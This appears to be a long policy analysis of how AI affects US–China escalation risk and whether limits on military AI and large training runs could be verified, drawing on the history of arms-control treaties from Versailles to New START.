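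Even after an attacker finds a missile truck, the truck can move before a weapon arrives. At 40 kilometres an hour, it could be anywhere within a 20-kilometre radius after half an hour, an area of about 1,250 square kilometres. If a nuclear warhead could destroy the truck within five kilometres of the blast, the attacker would need at least 16 warheads to cover that area. Roads and terrain would narrow the search, as would a drone that kept the truck in view. But Horowitz doubts that an attacker could track and strike many trucks at once across a large country that was trying to hide them.

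An attacker also has to find almost every launcher. Suppose China had 60 mobile launchers and the United States had a 95 per cent chance of destroying each one. The chance of destroying all 60 would be only about 5 per cent, and three would survive on average. Even at 99 per cent, at least one launcher would survive nearly half the time. The calculation assumes that each launcher's survival is independent of the others', so it would understate the chance of losing all 60 if AI discovered a flaw in the way China hides all of them.

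Submarines are even harder to track. Small underwater drones have little power, and radio waves barely travel through seawater, so a drone that found a submarine would struggle to report it. Chinese submarines have to pass through known narrow passages to reach the open Pacific, but Horowitz thinks monitoring even those would take a huge number of sensors, better batteries and better AI.

The side hiding its nuclear forces can also respond. In an interview with the careers charity 80,000 Hours, Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani list decoys, camouflage, tunnels, movement at night and attacks on satellites. Many of these measures cost much less than a worldwide system of sensors. They support James Fearon's view that countermeasures could keep nuclear forces safe even from superintelligence.

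AI Frontiers' *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* gives the best reason to doubt that reply. It argues that by the mid-2030s AI could make military equipment ten times cheaper to develop and build, so the country with the best AI could produce sensors and weapons faster than a rival could produce countermeasures. This is possible, but it depends on factories as well as software, and China has more manufacturing capacity than the United States. The rival would probably also notice the build-up in time to respond, though it might respond by attacking early.

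Horowitz argues that the countries most confident that they could retaliate after a nuclear attack are the least likely to take dangerous risks with AI. The United States has a large arsenal and quiet submarines, so it has little reason to automate its response. China has fewer warheads and noisier submarines, and the Pentagon says it is developing the ability to launch missiles on warning of an attack. Fear of American progress in finding its weapons could therefore push China towards the fast, automated response that Americans fear, long before the detection technology works. China's growing arsenal may reduce this danger by making Beijing more confident that enough of its weapons would survive.

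### How strong the evidence is

| Mechanism | Strength of the evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Over-trust in machine advice | Moderate | The experiments used simple tasks with nothing at stake, and they suggest that training helps |
| Doubt over intent | Moderate for the danger, weak for AI's part in it | Past losses of single drones did not lead to war |
| Less time to decide | Moderate for faster targeting, weak for rushed leaders | The test of deadlines used language models and desperate plots |
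| Fear of losing a nuclear deterrent | Moderate for the fear, weak for the capability | Nobody outside the two governments knows how well each can track the other's forces |
| Automated systems reacting to each other | Weak | It rests on analogies with financial markets |

The strength of the evidence for each danger is a poor guide to how serious it is. Over-trust in AI has the best evidence partly because researchers can easily test it on students, and many of the mistakes it causes would be corrected with no harm beyond embarrassment. A Chinese decision to launch nuclear weapons on warning of an attack would be far more dangerous, but researchers can't test that in an experiment. On balance, AI probably makes a US–China crisis somewhat more likely to escalate while both militaries are still learning what their systems can do, but nobody has a sound basis for estimating by how much.

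## Whether limits on military AI could be verified

Even if both governments wanted to reduce these dangers, neither would give up a useful weapon without a way to check that the other had done the same. Sceptics doubt that such checks are possible. Dodge and Hochberg think AI leaves inspectors nothing useful to count, and Ferguson expects that any inspector with enough access would spy. How right they are depends on what an agreement limits.

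### Why inspections can be dangerous

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that an arms-control deal must reveal enough for each side to catch the other cheating, but not so much that one side learns how to defeat the other. Often no level of inspection meets both conditions.

Iraq, for example, obstructed the most intrusive inspections after the Gulf War of 1991, even though it had no banned weapons left to hide. The office that had concealed its weapons programmes also guarded Saddam Hussein, so anyone who inspected it could learn how to overthrow him. Saddam had reason to fear this, because the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. But senior American officials took his refusals as evidence that he still had banned weapons.

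Coe and Vaynman also express the need for detection as a formula. Leaving out a small adjustment for delay, a country will keep to a deal if:

(λ + τ(1 − λ)) × S ≥ λG − k

Here λ is the chance that cheating produces a new weapon before the other side can respond, and τ is the chance of catching the cheater if the cheating has not produced one. S is what the two countries together save by avoiding an arms race, which is the most they can use to reward compliance. G is what the cheater would gain from the new weapon, and k is the cost of trying to build it.

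Suppose S is 10, G is 30, k is 1 and λ is 0.2. The right side is 5 and the left side is 2 + 8τ, so the deal holds if the chance of detection is at least 37.5 per cent. Now suppose the forbidden step is a software change that nearly always works within a day, so that λ is 0.9. The right side rises to 26, but the left side cannot exceed 10 even if detection is certain. Coe and Vaynman designed the model for weapons that take time to build, so this example goes beyond its intended use. It still shows that speed matters as well as secrecy, because catching a violation does little good if the violator already has what it wanted.

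Political scientists have identified two features of a technology that make it harder to meet both conditions. If the military version is hard to tell from the civilian one, inspectors have to examine it more closely. If armed forces and businesses use the technology widely, close inspection reveals more about things the agreement does not cover.

| Technology | Can outsiders tell the military version from the civilian one? | How widespread is it? |
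|---|---|---|
| Nuclear missile in a silo | Yes | A few sites and purposes |
| Warship | Yes | Ships have many military and civilian uses |
| Uranium enrichment plant | Not without inspection | A few sites and purposes |
| Small drone | Often not | Throughout armed forces and the economy |
| Targeting or planning software | No | Similar software is everywhere |
| Large AI training run | No | A limited number of large sites, but the finished model can go anywhere |

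Agreements have been rarest where weapons are hard to distinguish from civilian technology and inspections would reveal too many secrets. The United States and the Soviet Union tried three times between 1978 and 1989 to limit anti-satellite weapons, and failed each time. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it, and American officials thought inspections close enough to tell the difference would expose too much of their space programme.

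Most military AI has both problems. Large training runs are more like enrichment plants, because they need special equipment in a limited number of places. But a data centre may hold the secrets of thousands of companies and several government departments, so inspecting one is more sensitive than inspecting an enrichment plant.

### Human control of a weapon

If the two countries agreed that no armed drone may attack without a person's approval, in many designs only the software would enforce the rule, by making the drone wait for a coded message from its operator before firing. An update could remove that step without any visible change to the drone. Even if a drone passed inspection, its owner could send an illegal version of the software to the whole fleet later that day.

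Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, call this the "software update problem" and discuss several ways around it. One is to build the drone so that its AI has no connection to the firing mechanism. The owner might still cheat by having a computer at headquarters, rather than an officer, send the approval to fire. But the drone would then depend on a radio link that an enemy could jam, so the owner would lose much of the benefit of autonomy. The main difficulty is that inspectors would have to study the design and check that each drone matched it, and Harack and colleagues point out that an enemy can use nearly any detail of a weapon's design to work out how to counter it.

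Inspectors could also check a drone's software by its fingerprint, a short string of characters calculated from a file. Even a tiny change to the file produces a different fingerprint. Inspectors would watch technicians load approved software at a neutral site and record its fingerprint, then compare it with that of the software on any drone they examined later, perhaps a wrecked one. The drone would encrypt the software with a key that exists only in its hardware, so the inspectors could never read the program. Harack and colleagues know of no existing equipment that does all this, and they consider its feasibility very uncertain. A stricter version would prevent updates by tying each drone permanently to one program. Few armies would accept that, because they often change their drones' software, for example to cope with new kinds of jamming.

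Sealed logs could help to prove a violation afterward, though they would not prevent one. The weapon would record each attack, including what its sensors detected and when a person approved the strike. The country that owned the weapon would keep the record secret and send the other country only a digital fingerprint, a short code computed from the record. It might send these codes in weekly batches to hide how many weapons were in use. In a dispute, it would open the record in front of neutral experts, who could use the fingerprint to check whether anyone had altered the record.

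A log like this could show how carefully people supervised the weapons. If one officer approved 300 strikes in an hour, he would have had an average of 12 seconds for each. But a matching fingerprint proves only that nobody changed the record afterwards. A government could falsify the record from the start by having a program use an officer's approval code, or leave some weapons out of the system. A drone on a long patrol might also collect more data than it could store. And neither government is likely to open its combat records during a war, when the information would matter most.

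Examining wreckage after an incident has different weaknesses. Experts might find that a drone was able to attack without human approval, but not that it did. The country that recovered the drone could tamper with it, and the country that lost it would not want an opponent studying its software. Armies can also design a drone's memory to erase itself. Wreckage is most useful as a deterrent, since a government that regularly removed human approval would risk an enemy recovering the proof.

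Harack and colleagues rate the verifiability of rules on AI weapons as "very limited" today and "limited" even after five years of serious effort. The sceptics are therefore largely right about human control. Their case is even stronger for decision-support systems, where a person already approves each strike and the question is how much thought that person gives it. Their case is also very strong for nuclear command. Both countries hide how their launch orders work because an enemy could use that knowledge to block them, so neither is likely to let inspectors confirm that it is keeping the 2024 pledge on nuclear weapons. Harack and colleagues also think robust agreements on building cyber weapons are infeasible, because states can develop and stockpile them in secret.

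### Numbers of drones and launchers

Satellites are good at finding large things that stay in one place. Coe and Vaynman note that Cold War satellites could reliably monitor missiles in fixed silos, but that missiles on mobile launchers could avoid detection by moving at night.

The same is true of uncrewed weapons. China's very large uncrewed submarines need docks, and satellites can photograph drone boats in harbour. The sharpest commercial satellite images show details about 30 centimetres across, so a six-metre boat would be about 20 pixels long and a small four-rotor drone would be only one or two. Military satellites may show finer detail, but their cameras cannot see inside a warehouse or a closed shipping container.

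Inspectors can check for hidden drone launchers by opening a random sample of containers. Suppose a navy declares 1,000 containers and says that none holds a launcher, but 50 do. By opening only 45 at random, inspectors would have about a 90 per cent chance of finding at least one launcher (1 − 0.95⁴⁵). But visits to declared sites would not reveal launchers at a site the navy had kept secret. To find those, the other country would need good intelligence or the right to visit any suspicious place at short notice. The United States proposed such "anytime anywhere" inspections for missiles in the early 1980s, then decided that it could not accept them itself.

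Inspectors can count drones, but they cannot tell which ones can attack without human control. A workable cap would therefore have to cover a whole class of drones, such as every armed drone boat longer than six metres, including those that people steer by radio. Each navy would have to give up some boats that the agreement was not meant to restrict, but inspectors could check the limit by measuring the boats.

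Small drones are much harder to cap because civilian factories could replace them quickly. Between the world wars, the great powers failed to agree on limits for aircraft partly because factories that made civilian planes could soon make bombers. Ferguson's low estimate for Chinese factories in 2026 is 8 million drones, or more than 150,000 a week. A limit of 100,000 armed drones would do little to constrain a country that could exceed it within days by fitting explosives to civilian ones.

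The sceptics are therefore right about small drones but too pessimistic about large uncrewed ships, submarines and launchers. A government might still refuse inspections of these larger systems to hide how little it has. In the early 1930s, British officials feared that inspectors would discover how run-down Britain's stocks of war material were. The First Lord of the Admiralty called this the "bareness of the cupboard". The weaknesses that PLA authors describe give China a similar reason to keep inspectors out.

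### Large training runs

A large training run leaves many more traces than a change to a drone's software. An agreement might, for example, ban runs of more than 10²⁶ operations. An H100 chip working at about 40 per cent of its top speed performs 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, or about 3.5 × 10²¹ in 100 days, so a 100-day run at that limit would take about 29,000 chips. With cooling and other equipment, they would draw roughly 40 megawatts, about as much as 30,000 American homes.

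Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the American research organisation RAND, divide the task into four parts. A country has to show that:

- its reported training runs took place as it claims;
- the models, data and programs it used meet the agreed rules;
- its known data centres did no other large-scale work;
- it has no large hidden collection of chips.

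A country that wanted to cheat would do so where the checks were weakest, so even perfect monitoring of known data centres would achieve little if nobody looked for hidden ones.

| Method | What it could reveal | How ready it is |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite images and power records | Buildings that could hold tens of thousands of chips | Usable now |
| Chip registry | Which chips each owner should have | Partial sales records, but no shared registry |
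| Location checks | Whether a chip is near its declared site | Possible soon for some chips |
| Data-centre visits | How many chips there are and how they are connected | Usable now if the host agrees |
| Records made by the chips | Which programs ran | Some chips have the basic features, but a government could probably defeat them |
| Network taps and power sensors | Whether the reported work accounts for all the activity | Needs development and testing |
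| Whistleblowers, interviews and spies | Hidden sites and false records | Usable now, with unknown reliability |

#### Finding the chips

The 2024 survey *Verification methods for international AI agreements* reports that satellites can find large data centres by their appearance and heat, and suggests also watching for unusual power use. A registry would then track each advanced chip from the factory until its owner scrapped it. This is feasible in principle because only a few factories can make such chips.

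CNAS (2025) recommends that American companies notify the government of exports, re-exports and changes of ownership, which would be a step towards a registry. An agreement with China would also need reports from Chinese chip factories, and smuggled chips would be missing from the records. On Epoch AI's median estimate, the chips smuggled into China by the end of 2025 could supply more than 20 runs of this size at once.

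Location checks rely on the fact that no signal travels faster than light. A trusted computer sends a message to a chip, and the chip replies with a code that only it can produce. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a computer in Singapore gets the reply within 10 milliseconds of sending its message, the signal has made the round trip in that time, so the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away and can't be in mainland China. The owner can make the chip seem farther away by delaying the reply, but can't make it seem closer without copying the secret key that produces the code.

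Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen of CSET found that these checks and physical inspections were the two best ways to verify a chip's location. They recommend relying mainly on the checks, which are more cost-effective, and adding a small number of inspections. The Chip Security Act, introduced in the US Senate in May 2025, would require exported advanced chips to have security features such as periodic location checks, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*.

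These proposals are meant to keep American chips away from China. Under an arms-control agreement, many of the chips would be in China legally, and location checks would show that they had stayed at their declared sites. Beijing might not welcome these checks. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in its H20 chips, including that they could be tracked.

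#### Finding out what the chips are doing

IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* treats a chip's location, user and use as separate things to verify. Use is the hardest to verify because inspectors at a data centre can count the chips and trace the cables, but they cannot see whether the chips are running weather forecasts or training a model to break into networks.

Some AI chips can already produce a signed statement about the program they are running. This feature, part of confidential computing, helps companies protect customers' data. A developer could use it to prove that a training run was within the limit. But Baker and colleagues expect that people will still be able to circumvent such features until researchers solve several difficult problems. The United States and China would also have to trust each other's chips, and nobody can examine the whole structure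 of an advanced chip without destroying it. Even a better design would take years to replace the chips already in use.

Inspectors could instead attach simpler devices outside the chips. A network tap would record the data passing between chips, and a power sensor would show how heavily they were being used. If a company reported enough work for 20,000 chips but the sensors showed 29,000 running at full speed, inspectors would know to ask about the other 9,000. Harack and colleagues think engineers might design, build and install such devices in as little as several months. Baker and colleagues are more cautious, and list how to analyze the data and protect the devices from tampering among the unsolved problems.

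The two countries could jointly build and guard a neutral data centre to confirm what a training run did without exposing the model. The developer would record a fingerprint of its data and model at each stage of training. Inspectors would pick some stages at random, and the centre would repeat them to check whether the results matched. If the developer had falsified 50 of 1,000 stages and the centre repeated 100 of the 1,000, the chance of missing all the false ones would be less than 1 per cent. The inspectors would learn only whether the run had followed the rules.

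A neutral data centre is the best answer to Ferguson's fear of spying. The idea has a precedent, since American negotiators in the 1980s devised a factory sensor that could recognise a banned missile without revealing the technical details of permitted ones. But the data centre would be an extremely attractive target for both countries' spies, and nobody has built one that two hostile governments would trust with their secrets.

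Limits on AI are harder to verify in military data centres. Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, looks for lessons in the work of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks that states do not divert nuclear technology to military purposes. But an agreement on military AI would have to cover the armed forces' own computers. Harack and colleagues suggest putting some of these computers in containers that inspectors could check and fit with monitoring devices before the owner moved them to a secret location. Secrecy might protect the computers from attack, but engineers have not yet established whether the monitoring would be reliable.

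#### Using people as a check

Verification through whistleblowers, interviews and spies needs no new technology. Suppose each person who knows about an illegal project has a 1 per cent chance of revealing it in a given year. The chance that at least one does so is 87 per cent if 200 people know and 18 per cent if 20 know. The true chance could be far lower in a secret military project, where the staff are loyal and the punishment for talking is severe. An American intelligence agency would also be reluctant to show China its evidence if doing so exposed the source.

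Baker and colleagues call their methods "largely independent", so that one could catch what another missed. If three independent methods each had a 50 per cent chance of exposing a violation, their combined chance would be 87.5 per cent. But whistleblowing, interviews and spying all work best when many people know a secret and some are willing to share it. A small, loyal team could defeat all three at once, so the combined chance might be much closer to 50 per cent.

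#### What this means for the sceptics

Harack and colleagues conclude that states could not yet verify compliance with detailed rules on data centres, but could after five years of serious effort. Baker and colleagues also found a plausible answer to every technical problem they identified. Both groups were judging designs, and nobody has tested a complete system against a government determined to defeat it. A chip that protects a bank's data from criminals might not withstand the best Chinese or American hackers.

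Fujimoto and Benz raise a different objection, that researchers cannot yet examine a model's internal workings well enough to prove that it is safe. This matters a great deal for an agreement that bans dangerous abilities, but much less for one that limits the size of training runs, because inspectors can measure computing power without understanding the model. The claim that AI cannot be inspected is therefore too strong for large training runs, although no adequate inspection system exists.

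Even a perfect verification system would miss most military AI. Baker and colleagues designed their methods for work that uses thousands of chips for several months, and they note that small-scale AI is often enough for narrow military purposes. An army could also adapt a large model that a company had trained legally to military work, using relatively little computing power. Inspectors might be able to enforce a limit on all very large training runs, such as the one in MIRI's draft treaty, but not a ban on military models alone.

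### How better algorithms weaken a fixed cap

Researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with fewer operations. MIRI's draft treaty uses an estimate that the number of operations needed falls threefold each year. If it fell sixfold each year, a model that takes 29,000 chips to train in 100 days today could be trained in the same time two years later with about 800 chips of the same type (29,000 ÷ 36).

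| Years after the agreement | Chips needed if algorithms improve threefold a year | Chips needed if algorithms improve sixfold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29,000 | 29,000 |
| 1 | 9,600 | 4,800 |
| 2 | 3,200 | 800 |
| 3 | 1,100 | 130 |
| 5 | 120 | 4 |

The figures for later years are extrapolations. Progress could slow, especially if the cap prevented the large experiments that help researchers find better techniques, and a large model might not fit on four chips. But even two years of progress would create a serious problem for inspectors. The 800 chips would draw about one megawatt instead of 40 and could fit in part of an ordinary warehouse. They would also be too few for the methods Baker and colleagues describe, and a much smaller staff could run them in secret.

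A country could train more capable models over time while obeying the cap. If the cap stayed at 10²⁶ operations and algorithms became six times more efficient each year, then after two years a legal run could produce a model that would have taken 3.6 × 10²⁷ operations when the agreement began. The cap would still slow both countries, because without it they could combine better algorithms with more chips, but it would not keep AI below a fixed level of ability. According to Anthropic's Jared Kaplan, most of the company's 2026 Claude models took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, so this cap would have allowed them.

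To hold AI capability constant, the two governments would have to lower the cap to about 2.8 × 10²⁴ operations after two years and keep lowering it after that. Inspectors would then need access to universities and medium-sized companies, and eventually to owners of powerful gaming computers, because the best gaming chips are nearly as capable as specialised ones. Each reduction would also give both governments a chance to renegotiate the agreement.

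The United States and China could agree in advance to lower a cap on computation each year, but they would have to guess how fast algorithms will improve. If the cap fell threefold a year while algorithms improved sixfold, it would be four times too high after two years. One country might also discover a much better algorithm and keep it secret. It could then obey the cap, pass every inspection and still build more capable AI than the other, because inspectors who count chips and operations cannot tell how efficient the algorithms are.

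Harack and colleagues therefore want any threshold to include provisions for rapid revision. If the inspection system took five years to build, a cap written into a treaty today could also be obsolete before anyone could enforce it. Washington and Beijing would do better to start testing the sensors and planning the neutral data centre now, and to set the cap when they are ready to verify compliance.

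## What earlier arms control shows about agreements between rivals

An arms limit will fail if one side stops wanting it, even if inspectors can check compliance. No agreement on military AI is old enough to show how long rivals would keep it, so the evidence has to come from agreements on other weapons.

### What makes a limit last

In *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, Scharre and Lamberth (2022) compare more than forty attempts to restrict weapons, from ancient Indian rules against poisoned arrows to the 2008 treaty on cluster munitions. They find that governments want a limit when a weapon seems more horrible or destabilising than useful. Most countries have given up poison gas. Nuclear weapons are much worse, but the countries that have them have mostly kept them because nothing else is as powerful.

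An agreement must also draw a clear line between what is allowed and what is forbidden, and armed forces must be able to obey it in a war. Each side must be able to see whether the other is complying, and it helps if few countries need to agree. Whether an agreement is legally binding seems to make little difference. In wartime, armies hold back mainly because they fear the enemy will retaliate in kind. Nazi Germany murdered civilians with gas but never used it against enemies who could respond with gas of their own.

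Rules limiting submarine warfare broke down in the Second World War because they were impractical. Treaties of 1930 and 1936 required a submarine to warn a merchant ship and provide for the crew's safety before sinking it. But to do this the submarine had to surface, where it was fragile and the merchant ship could ram it. Hitler ordered his navy to follow the rules on the day Britain declared war in 1939, but began to relax the order within weeks. The US Navy ordered unrestricted submarine warfare against Japan hours after the attack on Pearl Harbor.

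Scharre and Lamberth's list includes four modern attempts to restrict how a weapon was used in war without banning it. The rules on submarines, landmines and the bombing of undefended cities failed, and those on incendiary weapons had mixed results. Complete bans usually did better. This is a bad sign for proposals to allow autonomous weapons if a person approves each strike. Once an enemy jams the radio link, a military that obeys that rule can't use the weapon, much as a navy that obeyed the submarine rules put its submarines at risk.

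### Limits on Germany and on five navies

The Treaty of Versailles (1919) cut the German army to 100,000 men and denied it tanks, military aircraft and poison gas. Allied inspectors worked in Germany until 1927, but Germany secretly trained pilots and tank crews in the Soviet Union. In March 1935 Hitler announced that he was bringing back conscription. Three months later Britain signed an agreement that let Germany build a much larger navy than Versailles allowed. Dodge and Hochberg point out that other countries knew about the violations but lacked the will to act, and they are right that detecting a violation achieves little if nobody responds. However, the victors imposed these limits on a defeated country, so Versailles is a poor guide to agreements that both sides choose.

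Britain, the United States, Japan, France and Italy voluntarily signed the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 to avoid an expensive naval race. It fixed the relative sizes of their fleets of battleships and aircraft carriers. For every five tons that Britain and the United States were each allowed, Japan could have three, and France and Italy 1.75 each. The treaty had no inspectors, probably because nobody could build a battleship in secret.

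The limits lasted 14 years, but navies shifted their spending to cruisers, whose numbers the treaty did not cap. Kaplan expects a limit on pretraining to similarly push AI companies towards more reinforcement learning. Japan also resented its smaller share and eventually refused to renew the limits. A freeze on advanced chips that preserved the American lead would put China in Japan's position. China might accept the freeze for a while, but probably not once it could make enough chips of its own.

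### Three agreements without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans the development, production and stockpiling of germ weapons. President Nixon had renounced American germ weapons in 1969. The Soviet Union joined the convention and then expanded a secret programme that came to employ tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat, and the Russian government did not admit the real cause until 1992.

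Scharre and Lamberth rate the Biological Weapons Convention "generally successful, with some exceptions". That seems generous given that the Soviet Union, one of the two superpowers, violated it, although most other members seem to have complied. The ban was clear and most armies did not want biological weapons, but other countries could not inspect Soviet laboratories. Negotiators later drafted an inspection system, which the United States rejected in 2001, arguing that inspections would not catch cheaters and could expose its own biodefence work and companies' secrets. Washington and Beijing could both raise the same objections to inspections of data centres.

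The Incidents at Sea Agreement, also from 1972, worked much better. American and Soviet crews had been harassing each other for years, and in May 1967 an American destroyer collided with Soviet warships on two consecutive days. The agreement required captains to keep clear of the other side's ships and banned mock attacks on them, such as aiming guns. Officers from the two navies met regularly to discuss what had gone wrong. Serious incidents became rarer but did not stop. In 1988 two Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American ones in the Black Sea.

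The agreement did not limit weapons, and both navies benefited from it because each sailed close to the other. The United States and China have had less success. They had been holding talks on safety at sea for three years when, in April 2001, a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance plane near the island of Hainan, killing the Chinese pilot. American forces patrol near China's coast far more often than Chinese forces patrol near America's, so Beijing has had less to gain from making such patrols safe. This may change as the Chinese navy operates farther from home.

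The 1995 protocol on blinding lasers, part of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), is the most encouraging precedent for a ban that both countries accept. It prohibits laser weapons "specifically designed" to blind people permanently. China had been marketing a portable laser that could damage eyesight, but it joined the protocol in 1998, and the United States joined in 2009. According to Scharre and Lamberth, no army has fielded the banned weapons. They think the ban succeeded partly because it is narrow. Armies gave up little, since they can still use lasers to dazzle people temporarily.

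The protocol also defines the banned weapon by its purpose rather than its technical details, an approach Scharre and Lamberth recommend for new technologies. The 1899 Hague ban covered only projectiles that spread gas, so Germany released gas from canisters in the First World War. China's definition of an unacceptable autonomous weapon could become outdated in the same way, because it depends on technical features such as whether the weapon learns by itself. A ban on weapons designed to hunt people without human approval would stay relevant longer, but it would require armies to give up far more than the laser ban did.

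### From the ABM Treaty to the end of New START

Nuclear treaties show that rivals can sometimes limit even the weapons they value most. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 allowed the United States and the Soviet Union only two sites each for shooting down long-range missiles, later reduced to one. In 1987 the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty banned ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) of 1991 capped each side at 6,000 long-range nuclear warheads under its counting rules. New START, signed in 2010, lowered the cap to 1,550 deployed warheads, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*.

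The arms control treaties between Washington and Moscow had complicated rules, but only two countries had to agree on them, and they applied in peacetime. They also limited things that outsiders could count. The INF Treaty banned all ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometers, nuclear or conventional, because a ban on only the nuclear ones would have been harder to check.

Inspections made a large difference to nuclear arms control. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) finds no known major failures in the strongest inspection systems, including those of the INF Treaty, START and New START. An older system for stopping the spread of nuclear weapons focused on sites that governments declared, and repeatedly missed secret ones. Baker could count only violations that someone eventually discovered, so the strongest systems may look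 better than they were.

Baker also found that every strong system grew out of a weaker one. For example, the United States and the Soviet Union inspected each other's intermediate-range missiles before they allowed inspections of long-range ones, which mattered more to them. By this reasoning, a modest trial at a few commercial data centres could be worthwhile even if it would not catch a determined cheater.

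Detecting a violation does not always save a treaty. In 2014 the United States formally accused Russia of breaking the INF Treaty by testing a banned missile. Russia did not return to compliance, and the United States withdrew in 2019. Both governments had also complained that the treaty did not restrict China.

New START declined more slowly. Before the pandemic, the United States and Russia made 18 inspections a year, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Nukes Without Limits*. They suspended inspections in 2020, and in 2023 Russia refused to resume them or to share data, though it promised to keep to the limits. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* reports that the State Department found no large-scale Russian breach, but thought Russia might have exceeded the warhead limit by a small number in 2024. The limits therefore mostly held for several years after inspections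 stopped.

New START expired on 5 February 2026. President Vladimir Putin had offered to observe its limits for another year, but the United States did not formally respond, according to Liang's *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty* (2026). President Trump wanted a new treaty instead. The expiration left the two largest nuclear arsenals without caps for the first time in more than half a century, according to PBS's *Russia says it regrets expiration of last nuclear arms treaty* (2026).

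China was a large part of the reason. Thomas DiNanno, the American official in charge of arms control, said that a treaty with only one nuclear power was "simply inappropriate in 2026", according to RFE/RL. China's disarmament ambassador replied that China would not join nuclear disarmament talks "at this stage". An agreement on frontier models could face a similar problem if a third country caught up with the United States and China.

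### Whether democracies comply and dictatorships cheat

Dodge and Hochberg's claim that open societies keep agreements while closed ones cheat fits only part of the record.

| Agreement | Main known violations | What became of it |
|---|---|---|
| Versailles limits, 1919 | Germany, both as a democracy and under Hitler | Hitler openly rejected them in 1935 |
| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | Few on battleships | Japan refused to renew it, and it expired in 1936 |
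| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | The Soviet Union, on a huge scale | Still in force |
| Incidents at Sea Agreement, 1972 | Occasional harassment | Still in force |
| ABM Treaty, 1972 | A Soviet radar | The United States left in 2002 |
| INF Treaty, 1987 | Russia | The United States left in 2019 |
| New START, 2010 | Russia stopped inspections and data sharing | Expired in 2026 |
| Protocol on blinding lasers, 1995 | None known | Still in force |

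The worst secret violations since 1945 were Soviet or Russian, which supports Dodge and Hochberg's argument. But Germany was a democracy when it began its secret training in the Soviet Union, and the US Navy abandoned the submarine rules as soon as it was at war.

Dictatorships have also kept demanding agreements. Under the INF Treaty, the Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846. In 1983 American satellites found a radar near the Siberian city of Krasnoyarsk that violated the ABM Treaty, and the Soviet government eventually admitted the violation and dismantled the radar. As late as 2021 the State Department certified that Russia was complying with New START, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Lodges Arms Control, Nonproliferation Concerns*.

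There is less evidence on China. China declared a small chemical weapons programme in 1997 and dismantled it, and the Arms Control Association's *Chemical and Biological Weapons Status at a Glance* reports that international inspectors have confirmed this. The State Department says China continued offensive work on germ weapons until 1987, three years after it joined the Biological Weapons Convention, according to The Washington Times (2022). The department also suspects that some current Chinese biological research has military uses. Beijing denies breaking the convention, and the Federation of American Scientists' *The State Department's Compliance Report Plays the Blame Game* criticises the department for offering little evidence in its annual reports. Together with the 2015 cyber pledge, these cases suggest that China complies more reliably where inspectors can check, but three cases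 are too few to be sure.

The United States has more often left agreements openly. Besides the ABM and INF treaties, it withdrew in 2020 from the Open Skies Treaty, which let members fly unarmed surveillance planes over one another's territory. Leaving is usually less dangerous than cheating because the other side gets a warning, typically six months under these treaties. That was useful when a new missile took years to build. But six months may be as long as the American lead over China in AI models, so a notice period would protect either country much less.

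### Whether agreements need a scare or equal strength

Governments have often agreed to limits after dangerous incidents or alarming discoveries. Within a year of the Cuban missile crisis, Washington and Moscow set up a hotline and signed a treaty that banned nuclear tests everywhere except underground. Collisions between American and Soviet ships in the 1960s led to the Incidents at Sea Agreement. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors learned how close Iraq had come to building a nuclear weapon despite earlier inspections, and governments greatly strengthened the inspection system.

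The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to the main nuclear limits once their arsenals were roughly equal. Fujimoto and Benz write that the United States first tried to lock in its nuclear advantage, and that arms control began after it had lost much of that advantage. Similarly, the Soviet Union agreed to scrap its intermediate-range missiles only after NATO had begun to deploy its own.

Of ten agreements that the parties chose freely, three followed a scare (the hotline, the test ban and Incidents at Sea). Four came when the two sides were roughly equal (the ABM Treaty, the INF Treaty, START and New START). The other three came about without either condition. Governments gave up little of value in the bans on germ weapons and blinding lasers, and the Washington Naval Treaty saved them a great deal of money. The United States could have outbuilt every other navy in 1922, yet it accepted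 equality with Britain. This count includes only successful agreements, so it omits scares that led to nothing and failed talks between equals, such as those on anti-satellite weapons.

The United States and China are far from nuclear parity. In Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, Trump, Xi and Putin promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that they set no timetable. The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) notes that Xi's statement left out China's usual demand that the United States and Russia make deep cuts first.

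Even so, China may not have dropped the demand. Trump told Fox News the same morning that China would stop its build-up if the United States gave up 2,000 nuclear weapons, and called this "a hard thing". If his account is accurate, China's terms would leave the United States with about 1,700 warheads in its stockpile, nearly three times as many as China had in early 2025.

The two countries are closer to parity in AI, but the United States leads in chips and China leads in drones. Each has something to trade, but negotiators would struggle to decide how many drone boats are worth a given amount of computing power. Such comparisons were easier in the Cold War treaties, which mostly exchanged missiles for missiles.

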